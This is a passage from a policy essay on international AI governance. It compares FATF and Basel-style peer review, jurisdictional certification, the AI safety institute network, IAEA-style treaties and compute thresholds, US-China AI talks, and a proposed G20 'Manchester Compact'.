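FATF published that evaluation on 1 December 2026. It gives the United States the lowest rating for the transparency of company ownership, the same rating as in 2016 (Pycraft, 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*). The country had started to fix the problem in 2021, when Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act. From January 2024, companies had to tell the Treasury who owned them. The Treasury suspended this requirement for American companies in March 2025 and permanently exempted them in August 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership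 Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*). The original rule would have covered 32 million companies. The assessors expect the new one to cover about 11,667 foreign companies a year.

The prospect of a poor assessment did not stop the Treasury from making the exemption permanent, which it did five months after FATF's assessors visited and two months before FATF adopted their report. The United States now has three years to complete its roadmap, which includes ending the exemption for American owners. It must report to FATF more often, but it is not on the grey list. In November the Treasury announced the report's adoption under a headline about FATF recognising the effectiveness of the US system.

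The scoring method can explain this result without favouritism. The United States scored high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and met or largely met 30 of the 40 Recommendations, far from the level that leads to listing. The scoring is lenient because it counts company ownership as one outcome of 11 for both Monaco and the United States, the world's largest economy. If an AI body scored countries this way, a country could earn good marks for consumer protection, incident reporting and staff training while letting its largest developer release a dangerous model. The body would need to withdraw a country's certificate for some failures, however well the country did elsewhere.

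Russia's case is more openly political. FATF has suspended Russia, and Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to put Russia on the black list as well, but Russia was not on the list in October 2026. The suspension keeps Russian officials out of meetings, but FATF doesn't call on banks to do anything as a result. FATF decides by consensus, so a few members with close ties to Russia can prevent a stronger step. In an AI body, allies of the United States or China could block action against them in the same way.

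### A certificate for countries

The most detailed plan to use market access for AI is Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Its authors include two Microsoft employees and Ranjit Lall, whose study of Basel II blamed the influence of large banks. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would practise jurisdictional certification, meaning that it would certify a country's oversight of AI instead of certifying companies or models. The system would work in five steps:

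1. The IAIO and national regulators agree minimum standards for AI companies, data centres and the regulators themselves.
2. The IAIO checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them, much as FATF does with its 11 outcomes. Countries that pass get a certificate.
3. Certified countries ban imports of products if AI from an uncertified country went into them at any stage.
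4. Certified countries also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs for AI to uncertified ones.
5. To keep its certificate, a country must have these trade limits in its own law.

The fifth step is the cleverest because the ban applies automatically, and governments would have to act together to stop it. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes a fresh political decision, which each government would rather leave to another. Trager and colleagues admit that such a strict agreement would be harder to start. They also expect that if one key market left, others might follow, leaving a weaker version or none.

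Aviation and shipping provide the main precedents. ICAO audits how well each country oversees its airlines but cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately checks countries against ICAO's standards and can bar a failing country's airlines from the United States. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. In shipping, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO) oversees, ports can inspect foreign vessels and detain those that fall short. Planes and ships have to arrive somewhere, and the authorities there can turn them away.

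National regulators would deal with the companies, so a developer's secrets would stay in its own country, as they would not if international inspectors visited like the IAEA's do. A small country could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms as a service. But the plan covers only civilian AI and excludes systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence. A government could use that exception to shelter its most advanced project.

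Trager and colleagues suggested that national licences might cover, for example, models that took more than 10^24 operations to train and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The two thresholds were consistent in 2023, because 1,000 of that year's leading chip, Nvidia's H100, could perform 10^24 operations in 29 days. This assumes that each chip runs at 40 percent of its full speed of about 10^15 operations a second.

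Developers have since built data centres with more than 100,000 such chips, which would reach the suggested threshold in about seven hours. The largest training runs have passed 10^26 operations, a hundred times that threshold. As written, the rule would now cover many models and data centres well behind the frontier, and regulators would spend much of their time on them. Raising the threshold could miss smaller models that reach the same abilities with less computing. Trager and colleagues expected to adjust it for this reason, so the IAIO would need a quick way to do so.

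Shlomit Wagman, who chaired a FATF group on risk, makes a similar case in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (May 2026). She argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites, while private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. She would start with broad norms and turn them into tests of real outcomes, because detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. Panels of public and private experts would then judge companies and states. Those that passed would gain market access, and those that failed would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but thinks only a wider group such as the G20 could keep up the pressure.

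Wagman has evaluated countries herself, and her preference for outcomes over paperwork fits what FATF found in 2022. AI regulation is harder to judge by outcomes, though. Assessors of anti-money-laundering controls can count convictions and seizures, but a country with no AI disaster so far may have good regulators or may have been lucky. Her panels would also let private experts help judge their own industry, which FATF avoids by using government assessors.

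### AI has no bank in the middle

FATF's list works because most large cross-border payments go through banks, which can lose their licences. Some AI products have a similar intermediary. A company that runs a model over the internet can refuse customers, and a government can penalise the company. Governments can also act through the few firms that make advanced chips, which are physical goods. But once people have downloaded an open model, no company can cut off their access. Customs officers would also find it very hard to tell whether an uncertified model had helped to design an imported washing machine. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products, and say export controls would have to keep evolving as a result.

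The buyers' incentives are different too. A bank avoids a listed country because it could be fined for handling dirty money, and it gives up little profit by leaving. A company that uses a model from an uncertified country may save a lot of money and face no penalty. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among American users of Chinese models, and warns that removing the models later would take years. An AI list would therefore need laws that make buyers liable for using uncertified models, and governments would have to pass those laws before companies became too dependent on the models to switch.

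The greatest difficulty is that the countries whose AI most needs oversight would also have to punish those that break the rules. Monaco was far more dependent on foreign banks than they were on it. The United States has the largest AI developers and designs most of the best chips, so a country that banned American AI would deprive its own firms of many of the best models. China has a huge home market and gives away models that other countries want. The threat of exclusion would work better on countries that want to host large data centres but must import the chips. This threat could keep developers from moving to countries with lax rules, as long as the United States and China had already agreed to follow the rules.

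## Choosing between a network of regulators and a treaty

An international network of government bodies already works on AI, but it has few of the features that make the Basel Committee effective. People who doubt that this network will ever control the largest developers propose a treaty instead.

### The network that already exists

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dates from November 2024. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, usually without power to regulate. The network's members come from the European Union and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (Britain's AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

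In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network completed its first guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance advises outside testers on choosing a test that fits the question, getting a model to show its full ability, and recording settings and scoring rules so that others can compare the results.

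Standardizing how institutes test models is modest but necessary work. Two institutes can get different scores from the same model if one gives it more time to reason or more attempts. Governments would have to measure dangerous abilities in the same way before they could agree on a limit, just as bank supervisors needed a common definition of capital before they could set a minimum.

| Feature | Basel Committee | AI network in 2026 |
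|---|---|---|
| Members' powers at home | Central banks and supervisors with authority over banks | Mostly testing bodies; the EU's AI Office also enforces the AI Act |
| Agreed standards | Minimum levels of capital and liquidity | Guidance on running and reporting tests |
| Promise to implement | In the charter, with deadlines | None |
| Peer review | Published grades for each member | None |
| Secretariat | Hosted by the BIS | Britain coordinates |
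| China | Member since 2009 | Not a member |

Basel also started without most of these features. It took 14 years to agree its first capital accord and almost four decades to adopt a charter and start grading members, so a two-year-old network could still acquire these features. But Basel's members had authority over banks from the beginning, and they used it to get the first accord. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed a joint capital standard, which foreign banks feared they would have to meet in New York and London. Japan joined them later that year, and the Committee published a draft for all its members in December. Most AI institutes could not do the same, because they have no power to keep a foreign developer out of their market.

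Only national legislatures can give them that power, but the British government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If other governments also wait, the network will have no national rules to coordinate.

The United States doesn't seem to want a rule-making body either. Its representative in the network is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. In February 2026, NIST (2026) described the members' agreement on testing as "preliminary consensus" and said the center would keep advocating for US interests in the network. Basel's members also defend national interests, but they then commit to what they agree on.

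China's absence matters more now than it did in Basel's early years, when Chinese banks had little influence abroad. Chinese companies now make the best open models, and China is building its own group of partners. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

### What a treaty could add

A treaty could impose legal duties, give inspectors a right of entry and set in advance what happens when they find a violation. The IAEA does this for nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They try to detect the loss of an amount of highly enriched uranium containing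 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for a first bomb. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its agreement, the board reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The agency's record shows that inspection and punishment are separate problems. Its inspectors missed a secret Iraqi enrichment programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and governments then agreed a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies in the country's account of its plutonium in 1992, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council the next year. North Korea still announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

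An IAEA for AI would also have to deal with the countries that the nuclear system exempts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons and did not require them to accept full inspection. These five, including the United States and China, can also veto Security Council action. An AI agency built this way would have no right to inspect the two countries that do most frontier development, and either country could block a response to its own violation.

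The arms-control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer precedent, because they bound the leading powers. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, each side stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's territory.

### A treaty that could pause development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty, which would let development continue unless the risks became unacceptable. Any developer that used more than a set amount of computing to train a model would come under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft and its risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause. The treaty would therefore give a network like today's the legal power it lacks.

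Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A single H100 chip would reach the lowest figure in about a month, so a treaty with that threshold would cover a student who ran one chip for that long. A thousand such chips would need more than nine months to reach the highest. Because any figure would go out of date, some proposals would have governments review it once a year, and others every couple of months.

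A harder problem is deciding when to order a pause. AISI has said that current tests can't certify a model as safe. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help an amateur make a weapon, but a model that passes may not be able to either, because laboratory work takes more than knowledge, so many results will be inconclusive. After an inconclusive result, training continues if the institutes have to prove danger, but stops if the developer has to prove safety, as some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would require. Who has the burden of proof could affect more training runs than the exact threshold does.

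A newer draft treaty avoids the problem by banning the largest training runs outright. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Inspectors would only have to measure computing, which is much easier than judging whether a model is safe. But today's largest training runs are already far above that limit, so governments would have to give up most further progress at the frontier. The conditional treaty requires much less of them at the start, so they are more likely to sign it.

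### Speed, secrets and rivals

Critics of treaties usually object first that they are slow. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, and SCSP designed its forum without one for that reason. The treaty banning nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named countries and several have refused. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took only 20 months to get from signature to entry into force. Legal form therefore only partly explains why some agreements are slow, as Basel's delays also suggest. An AI treaty could start with a few essential members instead of giving 44 countries a veto.

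Once in force, a treaty doesn't need a new ratification for every technical change. The members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on its list, and the change then binds every member. An AI treaty could let its members adjust the computing threshold in the same way.

A treaty can also be weak. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding, but it does not require countries to apply it to national security, and it excludes most research on systems that are not yet in use. A treaty on frontier AI would be needed most in those two areas.

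Wagman's contrast between privately built AI and state-built nuclear weapons matters less for inspection than it may seem. The IAEA inspects privately owned reactors and fuel plants, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention regularly visit commercial chemical factories. The convention requires each government to make its companies cooperate and lets a site withhold information unrelated to the inspection.

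The need to protect secrets is a more serious objection to inspections for AI than for chemicals. An inspector can't take away a chemical factory, but someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the whole product. Even friendly institutes keep some information from one another. According to AISI, Canada's institute argues that testers should publish their aims and methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

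One answer is to inspect the computing instead of the model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes that chips occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights they hold. The developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would sample some chips and check, inside a secure facility, that the logged fingerprints match the declared training. They could confirm that a developer followed the rules without taking its model away. But chipmakers would have to build the logging into their products, and inspectors would need to know where the chips are.

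The objection about rivals is the hardest to answer. A treaty that only cautious countries signed would slow them down while the others continued, and this could be worse than no treaty if the least careful developer took the lead. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspection despite their hostility, but each already knew how much damage the other's missiles could do. The United States and China may not yet agree on how dangerous advanced AI is. A treaty could be written to take effect only once both had ratified it, so that neither would be bound before the other.

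### Whether treaties work

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They gathered 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and ran a statistical analysis on the 82 with the strongest methods. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not.

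This exception for finance concerns binding agreements between states, so it is not evidence for the Basel model. Basel, the FSB and FATF have no treaties, and the review did not assess them. The review also did not compare treaties with soft law on the same problem, so even where an environmental treaty had little effect, a voluntary standard might have had less.

Two of its other findings are more useful for designing an AI body. Treaties that worked seemed to do so mainly by changing what governments considered normal, and less through slow legal processes. A network of regulators can also change norms, which weakens the case for insisting on a treaty. But enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. An AI treaty that consisted only of promises would therefore be unlikely to work, and adding inspections and penalties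 would improve its chances.

These averages may be misleading because countries choose which treaties to join. Some join because they already comply, which makes a treaty look more effective than it is. Others join because they have a serious problem, which makes it look less effective. The studies are also better at measuring things that happen often, such as pollution, than disasters that a treaty may have prevented, and the gravest AI risks are potential disasters.

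### Several bodies at once

Governments can use both networks and treaties. This would be a regime complex, in which several overlapping international bodies and agreements deal with one subject and none is in overall charge. For AI, networks could write and update the technical rules, and treaties could cover the few risks for which governments want inspection.

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, defend this approach in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They think a single world body for AI is unlikely and want governments to plan how separate bodies fit together. Huw Roberts and colleagues, writing in *International Affairs* the same year, also prefer strengthening existing institutions to building a central one.

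Bremmer and Suleyman similarly propose a separate arms-control track for the United States and China, alongside their scientific panel and stability board. The two countries would agree on limits that a third party could monitor, starting with advanced chips and data centres. This division makes sense because a broad membership can debate general standards while the two countries with the most to hide negotiate inspection between themselves.

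In their 2020 paper *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp described the dangers of both fragmented and centralised governance. When several bodies cover the same subject, a country can forum-shop by taking an issue to the body most likely to give the answer it wants. There may also be problems that no body is responsible for. But they warned that a central body could be slow, and that a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace.

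AI governance in 2026 already looks like a regime complex that nobody planned. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first full dialogue due in Geneva in July 2026 and the second in New York in 2027. Both are limited to civilian AI, and neither has the task of negotiating a treaty. The network compares testing methods, and the United States and China talk to each other directly. None of these arrangements includes the power to order a developer to stop a dangerous project.

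### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A permanent secretariat might have kept them going, which is one advantage of an institution over a series of meetings.

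Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). The first session was held in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including the talks in trade negotiations let them start early, but a trade dispute could now interrupt them.

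Later that month the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and Xinhua (2026) reported that the next round of talks would be in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The network of institutes does something similar without China. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Without a shared definition of a serious incident, each side can decide for itself when to report one.

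When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He mentioned no inspection, and it is hard to see how either country could check whether a human in the other's command centre had made a decision or simply approved a machine's recommendation. At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). This is far short of a treaty with inspectors, although arms control has also started with hotlines and general principles.

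### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November 2026 in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants countries to agree on four points:

- Humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
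- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AISI had warned him in writing that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that nobody knows how far this will go (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December.

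The G20 has a clear advantage over the network of institutes because China belongs to it. The G20 also helped turn a loose forum into the FSB. But its leaders' statements aren't legally binding, so a compact wouldn't be either, and because they decide by consensus, the United States could block any part of it. The points on human control and incidents are the easiest to agree on, since the United States and China have already accepted something similar. Independent checks would be harder, because both governments would have to let someone examine their leading companies.

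The third point would also show whether the compact had copied anything useful from finance. If leaders only endorse independent checks in principle, each country can decide what counts as a check. They could instead ask a named body to write a minimum standard, set a date for countries to put it into law and publish reviews of those that miss it. The leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). That leaves Britain almost a year to pass a law requiring independent checks, which would give it a working example to offer other countries.
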